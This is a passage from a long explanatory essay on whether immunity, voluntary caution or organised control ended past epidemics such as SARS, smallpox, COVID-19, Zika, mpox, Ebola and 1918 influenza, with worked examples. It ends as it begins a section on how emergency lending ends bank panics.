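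All these models assume that people respond to the overall level of disease. Caution works better when people respond to illness among those they meet, because it is then strongest around infectious people. *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (2023) compares the two cases. Both responses lowered the peak by about the same amount, but the local response reduced total infections much more. According to Funk and colleagues, in some models awareness that spreads near an outbreak can stop the disease completely.

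### Precautions that spread from person to person

Caution could end an outbreak without immunity if people kept it up after the danger had passed. *How complex behavioural contagion can prevent infectious diseases from becoming endemic* (Plank, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. In its model, people adopt a precaution such as wearing a mask partly because infections are rising and partly because others around them have adopted it. It takes contact with two masked acquaintances, not just one, to persuade someone.

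Let B be the share of people who take the precaution, and let τ measure how quickly it spreads socially compared with how quickly people give it up. When there is no disease, the average mask wearer recruits

$$\tau B(1-B)$$

others before giving up. The factor B is the chance that the second person needed for persuasion also wears a mask, and 1 − B is the chance that the potential recruit does not wear one yet. This number works like Rt for the habit, which grows when it is above 1. Since B(1 − B) is never more than a quarter, the habit can sustain itself only if τ is greater than 4.

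With τ at 5, the recruitment number is 1 when 28 per cent of people wear masks and again at 72 per cent. If fewer than 28 per cent do, the habit dies out once the disease has gone. If more do, it spreads until 72 per cent wear masks and stays there, although nobody is ill any more. When masks make infected wearers 70 per cent less contagious, the reproduction number at that level is

$$R_0(1-0.7\times 0.72)\approx 0.49\,R_0.$$

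A disease with an R0 of 1.8 then has a reproduction number of about 0.89 and dies out. Immunity cannot be the cause, because in this version of the model people can catch the disease again as soon as they recover.

A less contagious disease may survive because its outbreak never alarms enough people to push mask wearing past its tipping point. With an R0 of 1.4 and few mask wearers at the start, the disease becomes endemic, but a campaign that persuaded about 30 per cent of people to wear masks beforehand could eliminate it. If R0 is above about 2, the disease persists even when mask wearing is widespread. Better masks would help, but while τ is 5, even a perfect precaution can't hold back a disease with an R0 above about 3.6, because too many people still do without it.

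Plank and colleagues also found that the infection could be eliminated when recovery gave temporary immunity, but in that example they made people react 100 times as strongly to infections. Their model leaves out the possibility that giving up precautions can spread from person to person, which allowed infection to persist in earlier work by some of the same researchers. As evidence that habits can last, they point to East Asia, where the SARS outbreak of 2003 changed social norms about masks and people quickly put them on again in later outbreaks. This shows that people remember a precaution, but elimination in the model would require most of the population to keep taking it until the last case had gone.

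The researchers accept that such habits won't last forever. The habits need to last only until the disease has disappeared, although an infected traveller could then start a new outbreak among people who had stopped being careful. The model shows that caution without immunity could end an epidemic in principle, but not that this has ever happened.

### What makes an infection controllable

Health workers don't need to change everyone's behaviour if they can find the people who are infectious. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when it would be enough to isolate people with symptoms and to trace and quarantine their contacts. Both measures start with someone who is recognisably ill, so their success depends on how much of the spread happens before symptoms appear, or without any. It also depends on R0. The researchers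 concluded that SARS and smallpox are easier to control in this way than pandemic influenza and HIV.

A short calculation shows why. Let θ be the share of spread that happens before or without symptoms, and let ε be the share of the remaining spread that isolation prevents. The reproduction number is then

$$R=R_0\,[\theta+(1-\theta)(1-\varepsilon)].$$

Suppose R0 is 3 and isolation prevents 80 per cent of the spread from people with symptoms. If a tenth of all spread happens before symptoms appear, R is 0.84 and the outbreak shrinks. If four-tenths does, R is 1.56 and the outbreak grows. Even perfect isolation would then only lower R to 1.2, because it doesn't prevent the early spread. Isolating the sick can end an outbreak on its own only when θ, the share of spread that happens before symptoms, is less than 1/R0, or a third in this example.

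Contact tracing can prevent some of the early spread by sending a patient's contacts home before they become infectious, instead of after they feel ill. In the harder case above, tracing that prevented half the early spread would reduce R from 1.56 to 0.96. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes tracing as a compromise between treating only known patients, which often misses too many infections, and treating the whole population, which is expensive. Tracing and quarantine worked against smallpox and SARS but failed against foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock.

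Controlling a real outbreak is harder than the formula suggests, because people take time to report symptoms and cannot name everyone they have met. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes simulations of COVID-19 with R0 above 2.5, in which tracing and isolation stopped the outbreak when less than 1 per cent of transmission came before symptoms. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* concludes that isolating visibly sick people cannot control an outbreak if R0 and the share of spread from people with few symptoms are both high.

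Imperfect tracing can still shrink outbreaks substantially when R0 is close to 1. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulates bird flu spreading between people at an R0 of 1.1. In the simulation, health workers trace 40 per cent of contacts, and 40 per cent of infections cause no symptoms. Tracing and self-isolation reduce the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10, and the largest from 5,705 to fewer than 1,000. The benefit shrinks as the share of infections without symptoms grows.

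### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is the best evidence that authorities can end an epidemic without widespread immunity. The disease emerged in southern China in late 2002 and reached hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within months. With no vaccine, health workers isolated patients, traced and quarantined contacts, and used protective equipment to stop the virus from spreading through hospitals. In July 2003 the WHO announced that the known chains of transmission had been broken, after about 8,000 known cases and nearly 800 deaths. Even if many infections went unnoticed, far too few people had caught the virus for immunity to have stopped it.

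The timing of symptoms helped contain SARS. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* treats SARS as a disease whose symptoms tend to begin before patients become infectious. This gives doctors a chance to isolate patients before they infect anyone. With COVID-19 the order is often reversed, which may explain why SARS was so much easier to control. Scientists also collected and analysed data quickly while the epidemics were still going on, as Donnelly, Fisher and colleagues (2004) describe in *Epidemiological and genetic analysis of severe acute respiratory syndrome*.

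SARS most likely ended because health workers broke the last human chains of transmission and then caught new ones early. Voluntary caution and the season may also have helped. Funk and colleagues note that many people in the affected areas wore masks and changed their travel plans, and the weather was getting warmer in the northern hemisphere. But if caution had been the main cause, SARS should have spread again when people relaxed, as the behavioural models predict, and if the season had been, it should have returned the following winter. The virus did infect a few people over the next year, through laboratory accidents and apparently from animals, but these infections caused no new epidemic.

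### Ring vaccination against smallpox

Smallpox was a good target for similar reasons. Its rash was easy to recognise, patients rarely infected others before they felt ill, and no animal carried the virus. Vaccination could also protect someone in the first few days after exposure, so health workers who found a patient quickly could still help the patient's contacts.

In ring vaccination, health workers isolate a smallpox patient and vaccinate the patient's contacts, and often the contacts of those contacts. William Foege, an American doctor, tried this in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, when he didn't have enough vaccine for everyone. He used missionaries' radios to find out which villages had cases and vaccinated there first. Searching for outbreaks and containing them became central to the WHO's campaign to eradicate smallpox. The last person to catch the disease naturally was a hospital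 cook in Somalia in October 1977.

The method needs far fewer doses than mass vaccination. For a hypothetical disease with an R0 of 5, mass vaccination would have to make 80 per cent of the population immune to reach herd immunity. But if health workers protect 85 per cent of the people each patient would otherwise have infected, R falls to 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. In a country with 20 patients, they might vaccinate a few thousand people around those patients instead of millions.

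Ring vaccination still works through immunity, but only in the few places where immunity is needed. Years of mass vaccination and past infections had also reduced the number of susceptible people, so fewer people in each ring still needed protection. India, however, had vaccinated very large numbers of people and eliminated smallpox only after health workers began searching systematically for cases in the 1970s. An older approach, which *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing* calls the "Leicester method", relied even less on vaccination. It combined tracing, quarantine and smallpox hospitals, and was named after the English city where many residents refused to vaccinate their children.

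### Keeping control until the last case

The main objection to this view is that control without immunity has to continue until nobody is infected. Suppose measures hold R at 0.8 in an outbreak with 1,000 current cases. After 21 rounds of infection, about ten cases remain. If everyone then goes back to normal and R returns to 3, the outbreak passes 1,000 cases again within five rounds, so the measures have delayed the epidemic but done little to prevent it.

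Atkeson's simulations illustrate this objection. He added measures that cut transmission by 40 per cent for two years, on top of people's existing caution. If no vaccine arrived, the measures reduced eventual deaths from 1.24 million to 1.22 million. Some of the benefit disappeared because people relaxed when deaths fell, and most of the rest disappeared when the measures ended.

Delay saves many more lives if a vaccine is coming. With vaccination starting in January 2021, Atkeson's model predicted 595,000 deaths without the extra measures and 302,000 with them. His equations also make elimination look harder than it is. As in the SIR model, infections can shrink to a fraction of one person but never to zero, so the epidemic can always restart. In a real country, the last patient may recover without infecting anyone.

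The successful eliminations suggest another reply, which is that contact tracing gets easier as cases fall. If a city's health workers can trace the contacts of 50 patients a day, they can cover only a tenth of patients when there are 500 new cases a day, but all of them when there are 40. Foege's teams could likewise give each outbreak more attention as fewer remained. General caution gets harder to maintain as cases fall, because each person is giving up normal life to avoid a smaller risk. So tracing can keep lowering R as the outbreak shrinks, whereas with voluntary caution R rises back towards 1.

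This advantage depends on being able to tell who is infected. If most people who spread a disease feel well, the last few cases are the hardest to find, and health workers may not know whether any are left. Infectious people were unusually easy to identify in outbreaks of SARS and smallpox, so success against those diseases is weak evidence that the same methods could eliminate influenza.

Health authorities still have work to do after eliminating an infection if it survives elsewhere, as in Liberia, which was declared free of Ebola more than once. But they have less to do than before. When a laboratory worker in Beijing caught SARS in 2004 and the virus spread to several other people, health workers isolated the patients and quarantined their contacts. This stopped the outbreak without the rest of the world having to avoid crowds again.

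## Which mechanism turned real outbreaks

A falling case count doesn't show why cases are falling. Rt depends on R0, on how many people are still susceptible and on how much people meet, and different combinations of these can produce the same Rt. In this invented example, a disease with an R0 of 3 has reached three towns, and Rt is now 0.9 in each.

| Town | Share still susceptible | Meetings, compared with normal | Rt now | Rt if everyone goes back to normal |
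|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 100% | 30% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| C | 60% | 50% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

For a few weeks, cases fall at about the same rate in all three towns. If everyone then goes back to normal, cases keep falling in town A but triple with each round of infection in town B and nearly double in town C.

Case counts also depend on what share of infections doctors find. A town with 1,000 new infections that detects a tenth of them and a town with 500 that detects a fifth both report 100 cases. *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) describes two epidemics that both start with 800 undiagnosed and 100 diagnosed patients and produce identical case counts every day, although their reproduction numbers are quite different.

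The same problem arises with real data. Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence*, fitted four versions of the SIR model to the 131,574 cases that New York City confirmed between June and December 2020. Restarting the model at the start of each of three waves cut its typical error by almost half. Allowing for people becoming more careful as infections rose cut the remaining error by 23 per cent, but a second measure of fit, which takes uncertainty into account, hardly changed. The researchers could not determine how strongly or how quickly people had reacted, because a more contagious virus combined with more easily alarmed people produced much the same curve. The restarted models also assumed that nobody was immune at the start of a wave, so their better fit is little evidence about the role of immunity.

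### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Antibody surveys are the most direct test of whether an outbreak is running out of people to infect, because they estimate how many have already had the disease. If cases fall when only one person in 20 has antibodies, immunity is unlikely to be the main reason. Phone location data show whether people are going out less, but not whether they are doing so out of fear or because of an order.

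Dates can help show which mechanism turned an outbreak. If infections began falling before a lockdown, the lockdown cannot have caused the fall. But nobody sees infections as they happen, so researchers have to estimate when they occurred from cases, or from deaths several weeks later. Researchers can also look at what happens after precautions end. Cases should stay low if immunity was holding them down and rise if precautions were, although winter or a new variant can also bring them back.

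Comparisons between places with different policies are hard to interpret because governments don't choose their policies at random. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* points out that governments respond to rising cases and combine measures in many different ways. If a government locks down when the public is most alarmed, cases may fall soon afterwards because of the lockdown, the alarm or both.

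### COVID-19 in Europe

The first European waves of COVID-19 fell long before most people had caught the virus. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, worked backwards from deaths in 11 countries. They estimated that the average reproduction number had fallen from about 3.8 to 0.66 by 4 May 2020, when only 3.2 to 4.0 per cent of people had caught the virus. They put the share infected in Spain at 5.5 per cent, close to the result of a large antibody survey there.

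Immunity on this scale cannot explain the fall. In the SIR model, 4 per cent immunity lowers Rt only from 3.8 to 3.65. Tkachenko and colleagues argued that differences between people magnify the effect of immunity. Even with an immunity factor of 4.5, within the range they estimated for New York and Chicago, Rt would still have been about 3.2. Explaining the whole fall would take a factor of about 43.

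The reproduction number falls automatically as an infection spreads, because fewer people remain susceptible. Flaxman and colleagues' model includes this effect, but it makes almost no difference when 96 per cent of people are still susceptible. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) were therefore mistaken when they objected in a commentary that the model contradicted this principle.

### The dispute over lockdowns

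If immunity didn't turn these waves, precautions probably did, and the dispute is over whether governments imposed them or people took them on their own. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdowns cut Rt by 81 per cent. They also calculated that government measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths, compared with a scenario in which Rt stayed at its original level. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman described these as lives the measures had saved. He and his colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they call the scenario illustrative and accept that Rt would have fallen somewhat without government action, which would make 3.1 million too high. The scenario also leaves out the extra deaths that overcrowded hospitals would have caused, which would make the figure too low.

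The 81 per cent figure depends on an assumption about timing. In the model, Rt changes only on days when a government introduces a measure, so it can't drift down as people become worried. Most of the governments introduced several measures in quick succession and locked down last, which makes the effects hard to separate. The model also allows the last measure in each country a separate effect. In Sweden, which never locked down, the model attributes a 71 per cent fall in Rt to a ban on public events, but it gives the same ban almost no effect in the other ten countries. It seems more likely that the model assigns most of the fall to whichever measure came last.

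Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, made fewer assumptions about what could change and when. He used British death records and estimates of how long fatal infections last to infer the smooth curve of infections that would have produced those deaths. He found that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown began on 24 March 2020, and that in Sweden they started to fall only a day or two later. When he let the reproduction number change smoothly in Flaxman and colleagues' model, it also placed the British decline before the lockdown.

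Wood estimates that the reproduction number fell further after the lockdown began, and he does not claim that the lockdown had no effect. The British government had already advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and had closed schools and pubs, so the early fall does not show that people acted entirely on their own. His dates are also uncertain, because some of the people who died had caught the virus in hospital, which could shift the curve in either direction, and improvements in treatment could move the peak by up to a day.

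*Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* suggests that lockdowns may have played a larger role. Using reported cases from 19 European countries that locked down, it finds that the reproduction number was still significantly above 1 before lockdown in 15 of them. Denmark and Germany were the clearest exceptions. But this method also smooths its estimates over time, so in Austria and Switzerland, where the estimated number fell below 1 very soon after lockdown, the true number may have done so earlier.

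The disagreement is therefore often about a few days, and neither deaths nor case reports are precise enough to settle it. Lockdowns very probably reduced transmission, but it is much less certain that they were necessary to bring Rt below 1, and the answer may differ from country to country. More studies won't necessarily help if they have the same weaknesses. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of the British evidence, found that many modelling studies did not report numerical effects with margins of error.

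### Orders and voluntary caution in the United States

American counties allow a better comparison, because neighbouring ones often had different rules. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses under a stay-at-home order with businesses not under one in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work. They used phone data on visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May 2020, according to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*.

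Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. People began staying away before the orders came, and they stayed away more in counties with more deaths. They also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade, which suggests they were trying to avoid infection. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered by a similarly modest amount.

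This is strong evidence that fear kept most customers at home, but the researchers measured shopping rather than infections. A small difference in activity can make a larger difference to transmission. Suppose visits fell to 40 per cent of normal with an order and would have fallen to 47 per cent without one. If infections depend on the square of activity, as in Atkeson's model, the order prevents about 28 per cent of the transmission that would have occurred without it. With an R0 of 3 and nearly everyone susceptible, Rt would be 0.66 without the order and 0.48 with it, so the outbreak would shrink either way. With an R0 of 5, Rt would be 1.1 without the order and 0.8 with it, so cases would fall only with the order.

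The border comparison may also understate the effect of orders. A stay-at-home order in one county can alarm people in the next, and their caution would then count as voluntary. But ignoring voluntary caution overstates the effect of orders by a larger amount. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three types of method to American data and found that methods without a comparison group tended to overstate the effect of government measures, because people were changing their behaviour at the same time.

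Even a comparison group can mislead if the places differ in other ways. Bisin and Moro (2020), in *Learning Epidemiology by Doing*, simulated outbreaks in which people could infect only those near them. Immunity built up around the first cases and slowed the spread, at a rate that depended on a city's density and how far people travelled. A standard before-and-after comparison of the simulated data did not correctly estimate the average effect of a lockdown if cities had introduced it at different times.

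Later American data also fit the idea that people and governments respond to danger. VoxEU noted in 2020 that the reproduction number had quickly fallen from about 3 to about 1 across the country and stayed near 1, even though restrictions were much weaker after May. In *Epidemic Plateau*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2022) identified plateaus lasting more than a month in 77 of 213 countries. Neither pattern separates the effect of private caution from that of official measures, since people and governments both respond to rising cases.

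### Separating precautions from immunity and season

Most of these studies cover only the first wave, when immunity was low. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, followed the epidemic from March 2020 to November 2021, when immunity, variants and seasons all changed. For each of 28 periods with different restrictions, they compared the observed Rt with the value they would have expected without any:

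$$\psi=1-\frac{R_t}{(1-\phi)R_0}.$$

Here φ is the immune share of the population, estimated from repeated antibody surveys, vaccination records and the rate at which immunity fades. R0 varies with the season and the variant. The result, ψ, is the share of transmission that precautions prevented.

For example, R0 in the Netherlands was about 2 at the start, and the Alpha variant was 34 per cent more contagious, which raises it to about 2.7 in winter. If 20 per cent of people were immune, Rt without precautions would be 2.1. An observed Rt of about 1.07 would then mean that precautions had prevented half of all transmission. The researchers estimated that precautions prevented half of transmission in two periods, the first wave in March and April 2020 and the long lockdown in early 2021.

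In the summer of 2020 they estimated an effect close to zero. They had assumed that R0 was 41 per cent lower in summer, or about 1.2, so even modest immunity or caution could hold cases down. If the season mattered less than they assumed, the remaining restrictions did more to hold cases down than the estimate suggests. In July 2021 the estimate was negative. Nightclubs had just reopened, and people may have been meeting more than they had before the pandemic.

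Earlier studies, including Flaxman and colleagues', had put the effect in the first wave at about 80 per cent. Backer and colleagues attribute the gap to the time between one infection and the next, which they took to be four days instead of five to seven. With a shorter interval, the same case counts imply a smaller effect. If cases double every four days and the interval is also four days, each person infects two others, and halving transmission stops the growth. If the interval is six days, each person infects about 2.8 others, and stopping the same growth requires cutting transmission by about 65 per cent.

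The researchers describe ψ as the effect of government measures, but it includes anything that made people meet less or take more care. It separates the effect of precautions from the effects of immunity and season more convincingly than first-wave studies can, though it doesn't distinguish precautions the government ordered from those people took out of fear.

### Local immunity and the second wave in Manaus

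Lockdowns can also make immunity matter sooner. Banaji (2020), in *How do COVID-19 epidemics end?*, argues that lockdowns divide people into small groups, such as households and care homes, in which the virus soon runs short of people to infect. If one member of an isolated family of four infects the other three, the virus can't spread further, even if almost everybody else in the city is susceptible. This could explain why cases in London and New York fell when too few residents had antibodies to protect the city as a whole. Infections still reached new households, which could also explain why cases fell more slowly than they had risen.

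In Banaji's simulations, this mechanism reproduces the curves, but that doesn't show it produced them in any particular city. If he is right, the effects of immunity and lockdown can't be fully separated, because the immunity worked only while people stayed apart.

Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, seemed to have far more immunity. Antibody studies of blood donors suggested that between two-thirds and three-quarters of its people had caught the virus by October 2020. At the R0 of 2.3 that Nguyen and colleagues estimated, 70 per cent immunity would have brought Rt down to about 0.7 without any precautions. Yet a second wave arrived around the end of the year, and hospitals ran out of oxygen in January 2021.

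The blood donors may not have been typical, so fewer people may have been immune than it seemed. Immunity may also have faded, and the new Gamma variant was more contagious and could reinfect some people. Modest changes would have been enough to cause a second wave. If past infection prevented only 70 per cent of reinfections, Rt in this example would rise from 0.7 to about 1.2. If the variant was also 1.7 times as contagious, Rt would reach 2. Researchers still disagree about how much each change contributed. Immunity may well have been the main reason the first wave in Manaus ended, but it did not last well enough against a changing virus to prevent another.

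### Zika in the Americas

Zika is a better example of an epidemic that ran out of people to infect. The mosquito-borne virus spread through much of Latin America in 2015 and 2016 and caused severe brain damage in some babies whose mothers caught it during pregnancy. Cases fell steeply in 2017, and no epidemic on that scale has followed. There was no vaccine, and isolating the sick could not have prevented much of the spread because most infected people had no symptoms.

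Antibody surveys in Salvador, one of the worst-affected Brazilian cities, suggested that well over half the population had caught Zika, which is above the herd immunity threshold for an R0 of 2. The surveys are inexact because some tests also react to antibodies from dengue, a related virus.

Governments also sprayed insecticide and removed standing water where mosquitoes breed. But the same mosquito spreads dengue, and in 2019 the Americas had a record dengue epidemic, with more than three million reported cases. If mosquito control had ended Zika, it should have limited dengue too. This isn't conclusive, because dengue was also unusually rare in 2017 and 2018, so weather or some other shared cause may have hastened Zika's decline. Immunity is still the best explanation for why Zika stayed low when dengue came back. But Zika didn't spread evenly, so places that escaped the first epidemic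 may still be vulnerable.

### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, a relative of smallpox, had rarely spread far outside Africa before 2022. That year it caused more than 80,000 known cases worldwide, mostly among men who have sex with men. New cases peaked in Europe in July and in the United States in early August.

Caution could explain the peak. In an American online survey that August, about half of the men who have sex with men said they had cut back on partners because of the outbreak. People who answer such surveys may be more careful than others, but even a smaller reduction would have mattered if it was common among the men with the most partners.

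Immunity could also explain it, although only a small share of these men had caught the disease. In an invented example, 2 per cent of men have 30 partners a year and the rest have one. By the same arithmetic as in the town of sociable and quiet residents, the 2 per cent account for about 95 per cent of the spread. If half of them, or 1 per cent of all the men, become immune, Rt falls by nearly half. As with COVID-19, the protection would weaken if other men became the most active.

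Vaccination came too late to be the main cause of the first decline. Doses were scarce in the early summer, each took time to work, and full protection required two doses four weeks apart. But vaccination could have kept cases from rebounding. When men returned to their usual habits, later outbreaks in Europe and the United States stayed far below the 2022 peak. Temporary caution alone is unlikely to explain this, but lasting immunity from infection, vaccination or both could. Researchers still disagree about how much caution and how much infection among the most connected men contributed to cases peaking in the first place.

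### Ebola in West Africa

Immunity across the population cannot have ended the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone reported more than 28,000 cases among about 22 million people, or roughly one in 800. Even if health workers missed most infections, nearly everyone was still susceptible when the epidemic ended.

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by January if nothing changed. The actual number was far smaller. The warning assumed that there would be no more foreign aid and that local people would not change their behaviour, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of aid alone.

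Patients are most infectious when they are very ill, and their bodies remain infectious after death. Treatment centres removed patients from crowded homes, and burial teams prevented infections among mourners who would otherwise have washed and touched the dead. Both depended on local cooperation. Many communities also traced visitors, set up their own quarantines and changed funeral customs.

The timing of the fall in Ebola cases in Liberia is evidence against crediting the treatment centres built by the American military. New cases began to fall in the autumn of 2014, before most of those centres had opened, and several of them never treated an Ebola patient. Beds opened earlier by aid groups and the Liberian government, safer burials, and changes within communities could all have contributed. But they all expanded over the same few months, so we can't tell from the fall in cases what each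 achieved.

There may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose each patient infects 1.8 others on average, with 1.0 of those infections at home, 0.5 at funerals and 0.3 in hospitals. Halving all three brings the total to 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks, but halving only two leaves the total above 1. All three changes are necessary, so a researcher could make a case that any one of them ended the epidemic.

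### Influenza in 1918

There is less evidence from 1918. Scientists did not isolate a human influenza virus until 1933, so there were no antibody surveys at the time, and nobody tracked people's movements. Historians rely mostly on the dates of public measures and the number of deaths.

Philadelphia held a large parade on 28 September 1918, when influenza was already spreading in the city, and closed its schools, churches and theatres several days later. St Louis closed similar places on 7 October, soon after its first reported civilian cases. Philadelphia's peak weekly death rate was about eight times as high as St Louis's, but its death rate over the whole autumn was only about twice as high. This is the expected pattern if early closures slowed the outbreak and reduced overshoot without protecting people permanently.

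St Louis also had advantages unrelated to its policy. Influenza reached eastern cities first, so people further west had more warning and may have become careful without an order. Cities also differed in how many residents an earlier, milder wave had made immune. But deaths in St Louis rose again after it relaxed its restrictions in November, and other cities had similar relapses. This suggests that precautions had been holding the disease back while many people were still susceptible.

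The cause of the repeated waves is harder to establish. England and Wales had three, in the summer and autumn of 1918 and early in 1919. Atkeson's rule, in which people's caution rises and falls with deaths, could produce this pattern if people react with a delay. School holidays, weather and changes in the virus could also have contributed. All of these factors varied over the same months, so a model that reproduces the three waves doesn't show which ones caused them. Immunity eventually made epidemics of this size impossible for a time, but descendants of the virus continued to circulate as seasonal influenza.

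### When each mechanism dominates

Immunity is most likely to turn an outbreak when an infection spreads faster than people react, or when they can do little to avoid it. Zika met both conditions, because most infected people felt well and mosquitoes brought the virus into their homes. Immunity can also turn an outbreak early if a small group accounts for most of the spread, as may have happened with mpox. A survey of the whole population could miss the immunity within that group.

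Voluntary caution matters most when a disease is frightening and people can avoid it by changing ordinary habits. It can take effect within days, which probably explains why many first waves of COVID-19 slowed at about the same time under different rules. Government orders add least where people are already staying at home. They can still be decisive if voluntary caution leaves Rt just above 1, or if people would otherwise go back to work and school before the outbreak was under control.

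Organised control works best when infectious people are easy to recognise and few enough to find. People infectious with Ebola were easy to recognise throughout the epidemic, but finding them became easier only after safer burials and changes in communities had begun to reduce cases. Tracing could then deal with later flare-ups without waiting for the population to become immune.

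## The view that ready cash ends panics

One of the oldest explanations for how financial panics end is that somebody lends the banks enough cash to pay everyone who asks. On this view, most of the banks are sound but lack time. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, traces their trouble to the mismatch between deposits payable on demand and loans that are slow to sell at a good price. An outside investor who knows little about the borrowers will pay less for a loan than it is worth.

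### Two outcomes for the same bank

Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) showed that the same bank can prosper or collapse depending only on what its customers expect of each other. In their model, people deposit money without knowing when they will need it. The bank invests in projects that pay well if they run to the end but return only the original sum if the bank stops them early. It promises people who withdraw early slightly more than they deposited, which insures them against needing their money soon.

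Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 people deposit $100 each. Every $100 invested returns $150 at the end, or $100 if the bank stops the project early. The bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws early and divides the rest among those who wait. Let r be the early payment and R the final return, both per dollar deposited, and let f be the share of depositors who withdraw early. Each dollar left in the bank then pays

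$$\frac{R(1-rf)}{1-f}.$$

Here r is 1.1 and R is 1.5. If only the 20 people who need their money withdraw it, everyone else gets about $146 by waiting, so they have no reason to withdraw early. But if all 100 people try to withdraw, stopping every project raises only $10,000. That pays 90 people the full $110 and leaves $100 for the next person and nothing for the last nine. Anyone who expects this has reason to withdraw too, even if they don't need the money. Once 73 people withdraw, waiting pays less than $110.

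Both expectations are self-confirming. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots could move depositors from one expectation to the other, though the bank itself may be sound. A bank could rule out runs by promising only $100 to depositors who withdraw early, but then it would give them no insurance.

The bank could also announce that it will stop paying after 40 withdrawals. Enough money would then remain to make waiting worthwhile, so nobody would run. This works well only if the bank knows how many people need cash, because if 50 do, ten of them go without.

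Diamond and Dybvig discuss a lender of last resort but don't model one. They argue that such a lender could prevent runs as well as deposit insurance does if the bank's investments carry no risk, as their model assumes. The model therefore explains how a sound bank can fail, but doesn't cover banks with bad loans.

### When cash can save a bank

A simple model in Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, includes both kinds of bank. A bank has cash C and loans L, and owes its depositors D. Each unit lent eventually returns θ. If withdrawals exceed the bank's cash, the authorities close it, and the forced closure destroys a share ρ of the value of its loans. Two thresholds follow:

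$$\theta_{\text{solvency}}=\frac{D-C}{L},\qquad \theta_{\text{liquidity}}=\frac{D-C}{(1-\rho)L}.$$

Below the solvency threshold, the bank can't repay its depositors even if they all wait. Above the liquidity threshold, it can repay them even after a forced closure, so a run is pointless. Between the two, the bank survives if depositors stay calm and fails if they run.

An illustrative bank has cash of 10, loans of 90, deposits of 90 and equity (its owners' own money) of 10. A forced closure cuts the value of its loans by a quarter, from 90 to 67.5. After paying out its cash, the bank still owes 80, so the thresholds are 80/90, or about 0.89, and 80/67.5, or about 1.19.

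| Return per unit lent | Value of loans if the bank keeps them | Value after a forced closure | Still owed after cash runs out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 72 | 54 | 80 | Fails with or without a run |
| 1.00 | 90 | 67.5 | 80 | Fails only if depositors run |
| 1.25 | 112.5 | 84.4 | 80 | Can repay everyone even after closure |

This bank is vulnerable to a run across a wide range of loan returns. A run can destroy it even if borrowers repay every loan with 5 per cent interest. To be safe when its loans return exactly what it lent, it would need equity of 22.5 instead of 10, or 60 of its 100 in cash. A shared emergency lender is attractive partly because it lets every bank avoid holding so much idle money.

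Correia and colleagues model the lender as a market in which banks borrow from one another, fully secured and without interest, but the arithmetic is the same for a central bank. If the lender advances a share λ of what the loans are really worth, the upper threshold becomes

$$\frac{D-C}{\lambda L}.$$

If the lender advances 75 per cent of the loans' value, the threshold stays at 1.19 and the advance achieves nothing. At 90 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.99. Advancing the full value lowers it to 0.89, so a run can no longer destroy a solvent bank. But cash can't save a bank whose loans will return less than 0.89. Loans that will return 0.80 are worth 72, so they can secure no more than that, which leaves the bank 8 short of what it owes.

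The model doesn't determine which banks between the thresholds will suffer a run. Correia and colleagues describe one solution, in which each depositor has slightly different information about the loans. Depositors then run on banks below a single cut-off between the thresholds. Some solvent banks still fail, but they are the weaker ones, and the runs don't depend on sunspots.

### The rules of Thornton and Bagehot

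The case for emergency lending is much older than these models. In the 1790s, English country banks issued their own notes. When people stopped trusting those notes, they wanted gold or Bank of England notes instead, and both became scarce. During the alarm of 1797, interest rates in London reached an estimated 16 or 17 per cent.

The banker Henry Thornton argued in 1802 that the Bank of England should lend more during a panic, even while it was losing gold. *Last-Resort Lending* (Lacker, 2024) quotes his example of a man who exchanges a £1,000 note for gold. If the Bank keeps the note, there is less money in circulation, and the Bank can put it back by making a loan. Thornton therefore wanted a "special, though temporary" increase in notes during an alarm. He aimed to maintain the supply of money, regardless of which banks survived.

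Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, turned the idea into rules for handling a panic. In *Lombard Street* (1873), he wrote that the holder of the country's cash reserve should lend "quickly, freely, and readily" to everyone who brings good security, and at a very high rate of interest.

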